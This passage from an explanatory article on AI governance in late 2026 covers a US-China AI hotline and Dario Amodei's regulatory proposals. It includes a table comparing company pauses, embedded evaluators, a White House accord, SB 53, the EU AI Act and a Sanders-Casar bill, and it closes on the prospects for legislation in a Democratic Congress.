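After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a hotline for AI incidents, which comes with a continuing dialogue between the two governments. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The hotline could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country may build, and neither government has agreed to inspections.

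Amodei supports the hotline but also wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad. A larger American lead would give companies more time to be careful. The same measures could make China less willing to accept limits, since it would be agreeing to them while behind.

### Who can say no

The table puts the same four questions to each measure. The two American proposals would bind companies, but neither is law.

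| Measure | Who decides | Who can say no | Who checks | If one company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own pause, delay or 14-day wait | The company | Nobody outside it | Mainly the company | Its rivals can continue |
| Appeals for a joint slowdown | Each company separately | Any company | Nobody yet | The others may give up too |
| Embedded evaluators | The company that admits them | The company can limit access | Outsiders such as METR | It risks bad publicity |
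| White House accord | The companies and the President | Any signatory | An external auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | State legislators | Nobody can block a model under it | State officials | Fines |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators and the Commission | The Commission, for models sold in Europe | The Commission | Fines, or withdrawal from the European market |
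| Amodei's proposal | Congress, then an agency | The agency | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The agency could block its model |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress | Legislators, in advance | Regulators, under rules still to be written | It would break the law |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Either government | Nobody | Nothing, as it sets no limits for companies |

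Embedded evaluators would become much more useful if one of the legal measures passed, because a regulator could act on their findings. At present, a company can ignore conclusions it dislikes, or choose not to invite evaluators if it expects bad findings.

### The new Congress

Democrats take control of the House of Representatives and the Senate in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill on the dangers of AI. Republicans have followed Trump, who dismisses calls for regulation and argues that strict rules would slow the United States down and help China catch up.

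A president's veto stands unless two thirds of both chambers vote to override it, so Democrats would need many Republican votes for any law that Trump opposed. Polls show that most Republican voters want safety rules, which gives Democrats some hope of getting those votes. But supporters of regulation disagree among themselves. Sanders and Casar want a ban, Amodei wants a speed limit, and OpenAI's leaders want thresholds but have not proposed a law to enforce them. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described the reception of Amodei's plan outside Anthropic as chilly.

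Trump may be more willing to accept a law that makes parts of his accord with AI companies legally binding, since the companies have already agreed to them. The law would require outside auditors and prevent companies from leaving the accord whenever they wanted. It would be much weaker than a power to block models, and Congress would still need months to pass it. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January, unless it decides it needs more time.
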